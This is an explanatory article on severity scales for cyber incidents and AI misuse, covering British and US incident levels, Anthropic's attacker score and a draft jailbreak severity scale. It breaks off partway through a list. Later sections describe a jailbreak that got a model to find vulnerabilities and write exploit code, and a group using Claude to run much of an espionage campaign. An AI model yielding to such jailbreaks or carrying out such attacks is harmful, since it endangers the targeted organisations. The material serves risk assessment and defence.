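# Severity levels reserved for AI misuse and cyber threats that have not yet been observed

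## Severity scales and levels with no recorded cases

A severity scale is a ranked set of levels for grading how bad an event is or would be. Governments use these scales to decide who responds to a cyberattack, and AI developers grade their own models in a similar way to decide how much protection a model needs before release. The highest level on both the British and US scales for national cyber incidents is an emergency level, meant for events far worse than most incidents.

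Designers sometimes keep a reserved level in a scale, meaning a level in which nobody has placed a recorded case. Such a level is awkward to defend because there is no example to point to, and the lack of cases fits a future danger and an imagined one equally well. Any reserved level raises three questions: what it means, why anyone should believe it is needed, and when it should change.

### Order without distances

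Nearly all severity scales are ordinal, a term that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens introduced in 1946 for scales whose levels have an order but no known distances between them. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but it is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2, and the step from 3 to 4 is not necessarily as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Here is an invented scale for the damage from a single cyberattack. The costliest attack on record, also invented, did $6 billion of damage, so level 5 is a reserved level.

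| Level | Name | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | under $100,000 |
| 2 | Moderate | $100,000 to under $10 million |
| 3 | Serious | $10 million to under $500 million |
| 4 | Severe | $500 million to under $20 billion |
| 5 | Extreme | $20 billion or more |

Averaging severity levels gives a meaningless result, even though the dollar losses themselves can be added or averaged. A country that suffers one $50,000 attack and one $25 billion attack has an average level of 3. So does a country that suffers two $15 million attacks, although the first country lost more than 800 times as much.

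Researchers who grade AI harms mostly accept this limit. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for ranked categories because the people who judge severity have different perspectives, and because there may be no meaningful way to measure the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses MIT incident records rated from 0 to 5 for severity, but it works from the number of incidents at each level and never treats the ratings as amounts. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) takes a blunter approach, giving a chatbot's answer the level of its worst fault and separately counting the different kinds of fault.

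The medical scale also shows how to define a level without dollar amounts. Levels 1, 3 and 5 each have an anchor, an example that fixes what the level means. For faulty treatment instructions, the level 5 anchor is "stop your insulin", and the level 1 anchor is advice to try an over-the-counter saline rinse. A reserved level can only have a hypothetical anchor, because no case at that level has been recorded.

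Anchors of different kinds may not be equally severe even when they define the same level. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 5 covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and harms with no unit of measurement, such as authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, one event at the top level could be a hundred times worse than another.

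Some designers want a scale to show how much severity differs between levels, as well as their order. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards. It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale has no unit of damage, so it is hard to see how anyone could check those multiples, and in practice the scale is ordinal.

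### Severity and likelihood

Severity is how bad an event is or would be. Likelihood is how probable the event is over a stated period, and risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the two. A list of past incidents alone doesn't give the risk. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that one would also need to know how widely people use the systems involved and what share of incidents get reported.

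A reserved level is a claim only about severity. Its designers believe an event of that size would differ enough from smaller ones to deserve its own grade, and perhaps its own response, but they need not think such an event probable. Readers easily confuse severity with probability, and may mistake a frightening top level for a forecast or take a level with no recorded cases as proof that nothing so bad can happen.

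In the expert survey, a risk's mean severity score does not show the chance of the top level, which is the figure that matters for a reserved level. Each expert spread probability over the five levels for a given risk, looking five years ahead, and the researchers then reported a mean severity. Three risks tied at 3.49: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics between developers or states. However, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. False information scored almost as high on severity, at 3.44, but its catastrophic probability was 12.8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of these gaps may be noise.

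### What counts as an observation

Whether a level is empty depends on what one would accept as a case, and this differs with the thing that the scale grades.

An incident counts as observed if it happened in real use against real targets and somebody has confirmed and assessed it. Near misses complicate this definition. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. One was a database exposure on a platform for AI agents. The actual harm rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but exploitation of the weakness could have brought it to 4 or 5. The upper levels of a severity scale will fill much sooner if its designer grades incidents by potential rather than actual harm.

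An attacker's grade depends on what the attacker did or tried to do, and investigators usually see only part of that. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the highest-risk actors stood out by the techniques they asked the company's model for, but Anthropic expects this signal to weaken as AI-assisted techniques spread. The security company Recorded Future grades the maturity of the malware and the operation behind it. At level 5 on its scale, AI agents run whole campaigns with no human oversight. Based on evidence up to late 2025, its *AI Malware* listed no verified case at level 5 and one contested case at level 4, an espionage campaign in which people still had to step in at some decision points.

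Once somebody has found a jailbreak and shown that it works, it counts as an observed case on a jailbreak scale, but not on an incident scale, even if nobody has used it to cause harm. The grade needs a date because it can change over time. Anthropic's draft takes into account uplift, meaning what the AI system adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. As this baseline of other tools and skills improves, the same jailbreak can fall to a lower level even though the model behaves exactly as before.

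A capability threshold describes an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. Developers test for the ability, so they can find that a model has crossed the threshold before anyone has used it in an attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls setting thresholds for extreme cyber risk inherently difficult, partly because a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

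CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises for policymakers a framework by Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry that separates three kinds of evidence. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful task at all, performance is how well it does the task, and observed use is whether anyone is using it for that task in the real world. PromptLock was billed as the first AI-powered ransomware when it appeared in 2025, but it soon turned out to be a prototype for an academic paper. It is therefore evidence of plausibility, and perhaps of performance, but should not be counted as an attack.

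### Four ways a level can be empty

One hypothetical attack can illustrate all four. In it, criminals use an AI system to shut down a country's card payments for a week, causing $30 billion in losses, which is level 5 in the table above.

The simplest kind of empty level has clear criteria that no event has met. Nobody has carried out the payments attack or anything as costly, and the highest recorded cost is $6 billion. If somebody did carry it out, the $20 billion threshold would determine its level. A claim that a level is empty still needs to give the period it covers and the date it was made. New Zealand's second-highest level for cyber incidents, "highly significant", had no cases in the last quarter of 2025, according to NCSC New Zealand, the national cyber security agency. The agency responded to three in the next quarter, which its report *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*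 (2026) describes as the first since the 2021/22 financial year. Anyone who saw only the quarterly figures for late 2025 might have thought the level was reserved for events not yet observed, although it had held cases a few years earlier.

A placeholder level has a name or number but no criteria yet. Suppose the designers add a level 6, "systemic", and promise to define it later. If the payments attack then happens, nobody can say whether it is a 5 or a 6. The lack of recorded cases at level 6 is therefore not evidence about attacks, and the level's existence shows only that the designers expect to want another level. Anthropic left its higher AI Safety Levels without criteria when it introduced the scale in 2023.

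A level may also have been reached only in a test. For example, a security team stages the payments attack on a replica of the network and brings the replica down. The test does no real damage, but the team estimates that a real attack would have cost $30 billion. This result might well fill a level on a capability scale, but on the damage scale it is a precursor, an event or test result that completes part of the path to a level without reaching it. People could disagree about how much of the path the test completed, since the replica may have had no staff watching it and no bank ready to switch to a backup.

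Finally, a level may have no recorded cases because an attack that severe happened but wasn't recorded as one. The banks and the government may know the cause but announce a technical fault. Engineers may mistakenly blame a bad software update. Or criminals may steal the $30 billion through three million thefts of $10,000 each, and analysts may correctly record each theft at level 1.

This last kind is the hardest to rule out, and the AI incident record gives good reason to worry about it. Abraham and colleagues divide the life of an incident type into six phases. They call the earliest "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that it reflects the limits of detection and reporting. In their data on self-driving cars, taken from a database built on media reports, the mean delay before a report was 170 days, so a level that looks empty in June may have had its first case in January. The British evidence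 is useful but similarly limited to attacks the national cyber agency observed. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (November 2026), a trade association's summary of the agency's annual review, reported that no AI use the agency had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

Gomez and colleagues found other reasons that cases went missing. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what happened next, because the harm occurs outside the developer's systems. Their criteria also worked poorly for a wave of non-consensual deepfakes and for psychological harm from chatbots. Neither reached level 4 in any category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions, although regulators plainly treated the harm as severe. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores, and it had no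 descriptions for distress or loss of dignity. An analyst with complete information about both cases could therefore still have left the upper levels empty.

### Where the top level ends

Level 5 in the invented scale is open-ended. It covers any attack of $20 billion or more, so a $25 billion attack and a $2 trillion attack get the same grade. A closed top level, such as "$20 billion to $1 trillion", would make it easier to say what preparing for it would cost because it has a definite size, but a $2 trillion attack would then have no level.

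*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has a closed scale of six severity levels. Before rounding, the upper limit of the first level is 21, and each later limit is the previous one multiplied by the next Fibonacci number: 34, 55, 89, 144 and 233. These bands are so wide that the top level leaves a great deal of room even though it has an upper limit.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues has an open-ended top level, so two million deaths and the death of everyone would both be a 5. That level starts at one million deaths, while one forecasting tournament set its threshold for catastrophe at 800 million. Saeri and colleagues cite this difference as a reason the tournament forecasts were so much lower than their own. Their financial bands also have a gap just below the top level. As the paper words them, "severe" runs from $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins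 above $100 billion, so the $30 billion loss in the invented payments attack would belong to no level.

Designers can keep a level empty above the worst known case by choosing where it starts, whether or not it has an upper limit. The invented scale starts level 5 at $20 billion, and the worst recorded case cost $6 billion. If level 5 started at $5 billion, that case would already be a 5, and a later attack costing $600 billion could be rated no higher. The scale would then be saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the worst known cases from anything worse. An empty level delays saturation. But if the designers required the top level to stay empty and raised its starting point whenever a new record came close, it would be empty whatever attackers did, and its emptiness would not be evidence about them.

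## Cyber incident scales whose top level is defined by damage

On the invented scale, level 5 means at least $20 billion of damage, however the attacker causes it. Several real scales for cyber incidents work the same way. Their designers define levels by consequences, such as money lost, services stopped or people killed, and leave the method of attack open. They don't need a past incident that severe to define the top level, because they can take a kind of harm that has already happened and set the threshold well above the worst known example.

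The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a private British body, uses numbers to define the damage that puts an incident at the top of its scale. The British and US governments mostly use words, which leaves more to the judgement of the people who apply their scales.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's grid

The centre is a non-profit company that the insurance industry set up to grade cyber events by their cost to the UK economy. It began operating in February 2025, and its most severe grade is Category 5.

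The reason for grading by cost was partly legal. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* traces the idea to 2022, when the Lloyd's of London insurance market required cyber policies to exclude cyber war, but nobody had settled who would decide whether an attack was an act of war. The lawyers working on the problem concluded that an attack's scale mattered more than which country was behind it. An insurer can estimate a loss without proving who caused it.

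According to IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), one axis of the grid is the number of organisations that lost £1,000 or more in their UK operations, and the other is their total loss. The total includes losses from interrupted business, incident response and extortion, but leaves out regulatory fines and apology payments. The loss bands are under £100 million, £100 million to £1 billion, £1 billion to £5 billion, and over £5 billion. An event that costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations is a Category 5.

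Neither condition implies the other. If 136,000 organisations each lost the minimum £1,000, the total would be only £136 million, about 2.7% of £5 billion. In principle, a handful of very large companies could lose £5 billion between them.

To grade an event, the centre's technical committee first uses press reports and early data to decide whether a full review is worthwhile. Staff then poll businesses through the British Chambers of Commerce, partly to find attacks that the press has missed, and collect data on cancelled flights, datacentre outages and postponed hospital operations. They use these figures to build a model with an upper and a lower estimate of the loss. The committee challenges the model and decides on the category, and the centre publishes the result with its reasoning.

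Reports differ on how large an event must be to qualify. Computer Weekly puts the minimum at £100,000 of damage, while SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity* puts it at a potential impact of £100 million. The larger figure fits better with the events the centre has chosen to grade. However, Category 1 covers losses under £100 million, so this rule alone could leave it nearly empty, since it would mostly contain events whose losses turned out smaller than first estimated.

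### How far the 2025 attacks fell short

Before it opened, the centre tested its method on three events, and the ratings didn't match the press coverage. The 2023 attack on the file transfer service MOVEit hit more than 2,000 organisations and exposed the personal data of around 64 million people, but its cost to the UK economy was close to negligible. The centre rated a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, as Category 2. It gave the highest rating of the three, Category 3, to the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disabled Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

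The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. A scale based only on damage includes accidents as well as attacks, so the first Category 5 event could be a faulty update. Anyone using the centre's grades as evidence about attackers would first have to remove the accidents.

The centre's first live grading covered the April 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. National Technology's *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* gives the estimated loss as £270 million to £440 million. The second grading covered an attack in late August on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which had to stop production for weeks. Wells (2025), writing for Reinsurance News, reports an estimated loss of £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and more than 5,000 affected organisations. The centre graded the attack Category 3, although it was the most expensive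 cyber incident in British history.

| Event | Category | Estimated UK loss | Increase needed to reach £5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis, 2024 (trial grading) | 2 | £100 million to £1 billion | 5 to 50 times |
| Marks & Spencer and Co-op, 2025 | 2 | £270 million to £440 million | 11 to 19 times |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | 3 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion | 2.4 to 3.1 times |

By financial damage alone, the Jaguar Land Rover attack looks fairly close to the top level. But it affected only about 5,000 organisations, and the top-level threshold of 136,000 is about 27 times that.

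The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost an average of roughly £380,000 per organisation, compared with about £37,000 for an event that only just met both conditions for Category 5. The first average is crude, since the carmaker itself probably bore a large part of the loss. Even so, such a Category 5 event would differ from the Jaguar Land Rover attack in more than size. A longer shutdown at one manufacturer might push the loss past £5 billion while adding few new victims. Reaching 136,000 organisations would probably take the failure of something they all depend on, such as widely used software or the electricity supply.

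These gradings also depend on how the centre groups events. It counted the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event and left out Harrods, which criminals attacked at around the same time. Leiserson's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (2025) praises the centre for explaining that choice. Grouping could also decide whether attacks reach the top level, which no event has reached yet. Ten related attacks costing £600 million each would pass £5 billion only if the centre treated them as one event.

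Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* describes a team of four to six people, led by two actuaries, who spent more than a month on the Jaguar Land Rover estimate. The carmaker was unable to comment, so the team relied on public data and conversations with its suppliers. Five experts then reviewed the findings in a half-day workshop. The centre aims to report within 30 days of an event, but both of its 2025 gradings took more than seven weeks. A Category 5 event would involve many times more victims, and some of the companies that supply the data might be among them.

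### Volt Typhoon as a hypothetical Category 5

As of March 2026, the highest grade the centre had given was Category 3, so Categories 4 and 5 were unused. Ciaran Martin, who chairs its technical committee, has nevertheless given an example of a top-level incident. He told Computer Weekly that "Volt Typhoon, if realised, is a Category 5". Volt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that has gained access to critical infrastructure in the US and Asia. In January 2024 Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Congress that such groups wanted to be ready to launch destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. Martin thought such an attack could do hundreds of times more damage than the one Iran had just carried out on Stryker, a US medical technology company.

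Martin's opinion deserves some weight, since he would help decide the grade. But he is judging a hypothetical event without a published loss model to support his view. The centre counts only losses in the UK, and nobody has established publicly whether Volt Typhoon is present there. Computer Weekly also describes the potential victims as "tens of thousands" of organisations, which is fewer than 136,000. Perhaps the grid allows a Category 5 with fewer victims when the loss is large enough, or perhaps the phrase was imprecise.

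The hackers' access is a precursor that has so far done little of the damage the centre measures, so the centre has almost nothing to grade, even if the access is what a government should worry about. Unlike the grid, Martin's example gives a believable account of how one attacker could harm many organisations at once.

The centre plans to start grading US incidents publicly in 2027. It will need to decide whether to keep the same thresholds, since £5 billion is a much smaller share of the US economy than of the British one.

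### The British government's Category 1

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that Martin founded and used to run, has a separate scale with six categories, numbered in the opposite direction so that Category 1 is the worst. Category 5 on this scale is a "moderate incident", and the NCSC gives an attack on a small organisation as an example. A report that Britain has suffered a Category 5 is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

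ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system* reproduces the definition of Category 1, a "national cyber emergency". The attack must cause sustained disruption of essential services or affect national security, and it must also lead to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Category 2, a "highly significant incident", requires only a serious impact on central government, essential services, a large share of the population or the economy.

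No figure separates "serious" from "severe" or defines how long a disruption must last to be "sustained". The NCSC and law enforcement choose the category after victims report what happened, so the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* lists the names of the six categories but leaves out the fuller descriptions.

The definition of Category 1 covers harms that the Cyber Monitoring Centre does not count. Suppose a patient died because an attack like the one on Synnovis had delayed blood tests for weeks. Read literally, the definition would fit, because the attack caused sustained disruption to an essential service and led to a death. The same event could remain a Category 2 on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale, well below its top level, because the death would barely change the economic loss. Officials might still decide that a single death was not enough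 for a national emergency, which the definition allows.

WannaCry, the ransomware outbreak that disrupted English hospitals in May 2017, was rated Category 2. Martin told the Guardian in January 2018 that Britain had so far avoided a Category 1, although he expected one eventually. According to the UK government, the NCSC managed 204 "significant" (Category 3) or "highly significant" (Category 2) incidents in the year to September 2025. The count lists no national emergency, which is consistent with there having been no Category 1, but it doesn't officially confirm that and doesn't cover the following year. The published counts therefore do not show whether the NCSC had declared a Category 1 by late 2026.

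### Level 5 on the US schema

The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema has six levels, from Level 0 (white) to Level 5 (black), which is called "Emergency". CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* assign an incident to Level 5 if it "poses an imminent threat to the provision of wide-scale critical infrastructure services", to the stability of the national government, or to American lives.

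Level 5 differs from the top British levels because it covers "imminent" threats. Officials can declare a Level 5 before any damage occurs if they believe it is about to happen. The Cyber Monitoring Centre has to wait for losses, and the NCSC's definition of Category 1 refers to an attack that "causes" disruption. If Volt Typhoon would use its access only in a future conflict, it is hard to call the threat imminent today, but the same access might become a Level 5 threat as soon as a war began.

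CISA also has a numerical method for grading incidents, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. CISA lists eight inputs:

- functional impact
- information impact
- recoverability
- location of observed activity
- observed activity
- characterisation of the actor
- cross-sector dependency
- potential impact

An agency that reports an incident doesn't have to supply the last three, because CISA's own staff assess them. The Cyber Policy Portal describes the calculation as a weighted arithmetic mean that gives a result from 0 to 100. If r₁ to r₈ are the scores for the eight answers, each on a range from 0 to 100, and w₁ to w₈ are the weights, then:

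score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Suppose all eight weights are equal. An attack that scores 100 on seven inputs and 20 on the eighth gets 720 ÷ 8, or 90. A low score on one input can therefore keep an incident's total below the maximum even when every other input is as high as possible. Because one of the inputs describes the actor, the score only partly measures damage, and two attacks that do identical damage could get different totals if different people carried them out.

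The government's actual weights would change these results, and they aren't public. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone enter answers and see a score, but it uses notional values that differ from the government's own configuration. Outsiders can't use it to work out how severe an attack would have to be to score as an Emergency, the black level. A published cut-off for that level would not help much without the weights used to calculate the score.

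CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) describes the schema behind the number as a qualitative baseline for discussion that is not meant for quantitative risk analysis. It also accepts that an incident's severity may differ from one sector to another.

### The plan for a "black" attack

In November 2026, Matthews reported in the Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the US had drawn up plans for a catastrophic attack at the schema's top level. The story followed a run of disruptions, including a daylong Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights. US officials said they had no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious.

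CISA had already published the plan in December 2024 as a draft update, marked as pre-decisional, and public consultation on it had closed in February 2025. The plan applies to any incident at Level 2 or above, so it is not mainly a plan for Level 5. At Level 3 an incident becomes a "significant cyber incident", which typically calls for all of the plan's coordinating structures. The draft's sections on coordination and response set no further threshold at Level 4 or Level 5, so a Level 5 incident would be handled through the same structures as a Level 3 incident, presumably with more people and more urgency.

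The federal response starts with a decision about severity. The agencies in the Cyber Response Group, a body run from the White House, try to agree on a level, and the National Security Council decides if they can't. They consider the impact on the nation, intelligence about the threat, the geopolitical situation and advice from agencies that know the affected sector. For a serious incident, the government can then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to run the response. CISA leads technical help for victims, the Justice Department and the FBI lead the investigation and efforts to disrupt the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.

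The draft covers only the cyber part of an incident. If an attack cut off the power and people began to die, officials would handle those consequences under separate emergency plans, even though the same consequences would make the attack a Level 5. A government with an excellent cyber response plan could therefore still be badly prepared for a Level 5 attack.

### What damage criteria are good for

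The main advantage of defining a level by damage is that the definition still applies when attack techniques change, whereas one that described a particular kind of malware could be obsolete within a year. The Cyber Monitoring Centre used the same grid for a software accident, an attack on a laboratory and an attack on a carmaker. If an AI system planned and ran the next attack without human help, the centre would still measure the financial loss in pounds and the number of organisations affected, and would not have to rewrite Category 5.

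Inflation can still lower the thresholds in real terms. At 3% a year, £5 billion in ten years would buy what about £3.7 billion buys now. Unless the centre raises the figure, Category 5 will become a little easier to reach every year.

A more serious weakness is that a grade based on losses comes after the event. Ian Birdsey, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, welcomed the Cyber Monitoring Centre's approach but told IT Brew that a grade given afterwards would not help the victim in advance. The centre borrowed its five levels from the hurricane scale, and the comparison makes this problem easy to miss. Forecasters grade a hurricane by wind speed, which they can measure while the storm is still at sea, and use the grade to predict damage. The centre assigns its grade after adding up the damage.

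Damage criteria also do not describe how an incident would reach the level. Someone defending a water company cannot tell from the figure of 136,000 organisations which systems to protect or which warning signs to look for. The grid does not give the frequency of a £5 billion loss, which needs a separate estimate. Clear criteria make a level usable if the event happens, but they are not a reason to believe that it can. A designer could define a Category 6 for losses over £500 billion just as clearly, without showing that such a loss is possible.

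Supporters of a defined top level can reply that governments need to plan and rehearse before the worst happens, and can't do this for an event they have never described. The British scale supports this argument because it sets out in advance how a Category 1 rating changes the response, including who is in charge. Ministers take strategic charge through the government's emergency committee, the NCSC coordinates across departments, and officials work together on site where possible.

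The US draft supports the reply less well, because its thresholds for action are at Levels 2 and 3. CISA is legally required to exercise the plan as well as update it, and a black-level scenario would be an obvious choice. But the people running the exercise would need more than the level's definition. Matthews cites a 2018 report in which the National Infrastructure Advisory Council warned that a major failure of the electricity grid could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, raised more basic questions, such as how people would make phone calls with no service at all. An exercise can test answers to such questions, but the questions come from thinking through a particular disaster.

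Contracts and laws can also give a level practical effects before any incident reaches it. Leiserson suggests that an insurer could explicitly exclude a Category 5, or that a government could use the category as the trigger for emergency aid. Under either rule, companies would know in advance which losses they had to bear themselves. He contrasts this with the US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. As of November 2025, the government had never spent the fund's money, partly because officials found it hard to judge whether an incident met the criteria, which include a finding that other available resources are not enough.

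The aid proposal could be too slow. The British government announced a loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover in late September 2025, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre published its grade about four weeks later. If the aid had depended on that grade, the carmaker and its suppliers would have had to wait. A provisional grade could shorten the delay, but the committee would have to assign it while losses are still growing and the evidence is weakest.

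## Scores for AI misuse and jailbreaks, built from components

AI developers often need to grade the severity of a case before it has caused any damage, for example when they catch a customer building malware that has not yet harmed anyone, or when a researcher reports a jailbreak that nobody has used in an attack. They can't measure damage in these cases, so they grade other features, such as how much help the model gave.

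The usual method is to rate a case on several components, combine the ratings into a total, and look up which severity band the total falls into. Security teams know this kind of grade from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical", and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high".

A score built from components defines its top band before any case has reached it. For example, a hypothetical scale with four components, each rated from 0 to 3, has 256 possible combinations of ratings, with totals from 0 to 12. If the top band starts at 10, it contains 15 of those combinations: one that totals 12, four that total 11 and ten that total 10. The designers can describe a case for each of the 15 without having seen one.

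Such a case may not be possible in practice, even though the arithmetic allows it. A jailbreak might have to be very powerful and widely known to reach 12, and developers will usually try to block a powerful jailbreak as soon as it becomes widely known. Some combinations in the top band might never occur, or might last only a few days.

### Anthropic's score for attackers

In June 2026 Anthropic published the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which grades people who misuse its Claude models. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three components: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker wanted, and the observed or potential impact. The total puts the attacker in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

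*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

The rise is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample even of those Anthropic banned. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The data also exclude attackers who used other companies' models or used Claude without getting caught.

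The rise also shows little about the top tier, because most of the movement was from low to medium risk. Guru and colleagues report that the majority of accounts were low risk in the first half of the year and medium risk in the second. If "majority" means more than half, the high and critical tiers together held at most about 6% of accounts in the second half.

The average score was 46.8 out of 100. The strongest marker of a high-risk attacker was using AI to spread from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Even the 54 accounts that did this averaged only 56.4.

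### Adding and multiplying

Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of the three is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential will fail. Guru and colleagues instead add their components because they want to identify which cases deserve defenders' attention, including cases where one component is absent or unclear.

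The ratings below are invented. Each component is rated from 0 to 1 and has equal weight. The additive score is the average of the three ratings times 100, and the multiplicative score is their product times 100.

| Case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware developer, no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Middling on everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
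| Large attack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 72.9 |

The malware developer scores higher than the middling case if the components are added, but lower if they are multiplied, the same as somebody who did nothing. Guru and colleagues also describe an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Because the user has no bad intent, a multiplicative score would be zero, even though the model has produced something dangerous.

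The zero in the first row is also uncertain, because it could mean either that the malware harmed nobody or only that investigators found no victim. If the true impact is anywhere from 0 to 1, the additive score could be anywhere from 60 to 93, and the multiplicative score anywhere from 0 to 81. Addition makes the missing rating matter less, but it also gives a fairly high score to someone who may never have harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues accept this drawback, and describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not as predictions that an attack will succeed.

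Both formulas give 100 only when every component has the highest rating, but they can differ on which other cases reach the top tier. If that tier starts at 80, ratings of 1, 1 and 0.4 just qualify by addition but score only 40 by multiplication.

Adding component scores can also keep a tier empty when evidence is missing. With three equal components, an attacker with a zero on one can't score more than 67. If investigators never found the victims and rated the impact at zero, the attacker could not reach a tier that starts at 80. ARiES partly fixes this by counting potential impact, but then someone has to estimate what the malware could have done.

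### GTG-1002 and saturation

One attacker, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored the full 100. Anthropic reported the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, using Claude to carry out much of the operation and not just to give advice.

GTG-1002 was distinguished by the software it had built around Claude to link the stages of an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, has no entry for this kind of behaviour. The group used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more, so counting techniques would not have singled it out.

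The maximum score is therefore not reserved for threats that have not yet been observed, and the scale cannot show that a later campaign is more severe. If a second group ran the same kind of campaign against ten times as many targets, and a third did so with no human involvement and also destroyed the systems it entered, neither could score more than 100. The score would distinguish both from an ordinary malware developer, but not from GTG-1002 or from each other.

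Guru and colleagues tested whether technical skill was deciding the ranking by removing it from the score. The top six attackers stayed in the same order. Across all 832 accounts, the old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. This makes it less likely that GTG-1002 came first because of one questionable component. The test doesn't address saturation, since a ranking of known attackers can't show how much worse the next one might be.

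Anthropic knew about GTG-1002 when it published the score, so it could have left room above the campaign. Recorded Future left room on its malware scale, where what appears to be the same campaign is a contested example of level 4, one below the top. Doing the same would have been difficult for Anthropic, which would have had to decide whether its worst known case deserved a 60 or a 90 with no worse case for comparison. But readers could easily take a score of 100 to mean that an AI-assisted attack can't get any worse, when it means only that the campaign reached the top of this particular scale.

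### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks came out of a dispute over one jailbreak. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave only a few trusted partners access to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government put export controls on both models three days later, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The controls required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next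 day.

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. In its own tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Such a test can overstate the weaker models' ability, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has said where to look, and Anthropic's post doesn't describe how its testers prompted the models. If the result holds, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have.

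The jailbreak was minor, but the response left users without access for nearly three weeks, and the new safety filter that Anthropic trained to block the technique also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

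In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with industry partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Assessors rate a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top rating, 4, requires expert-level output or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
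- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same jailbreak works on. One that works on only a single vulnerability rates 0.
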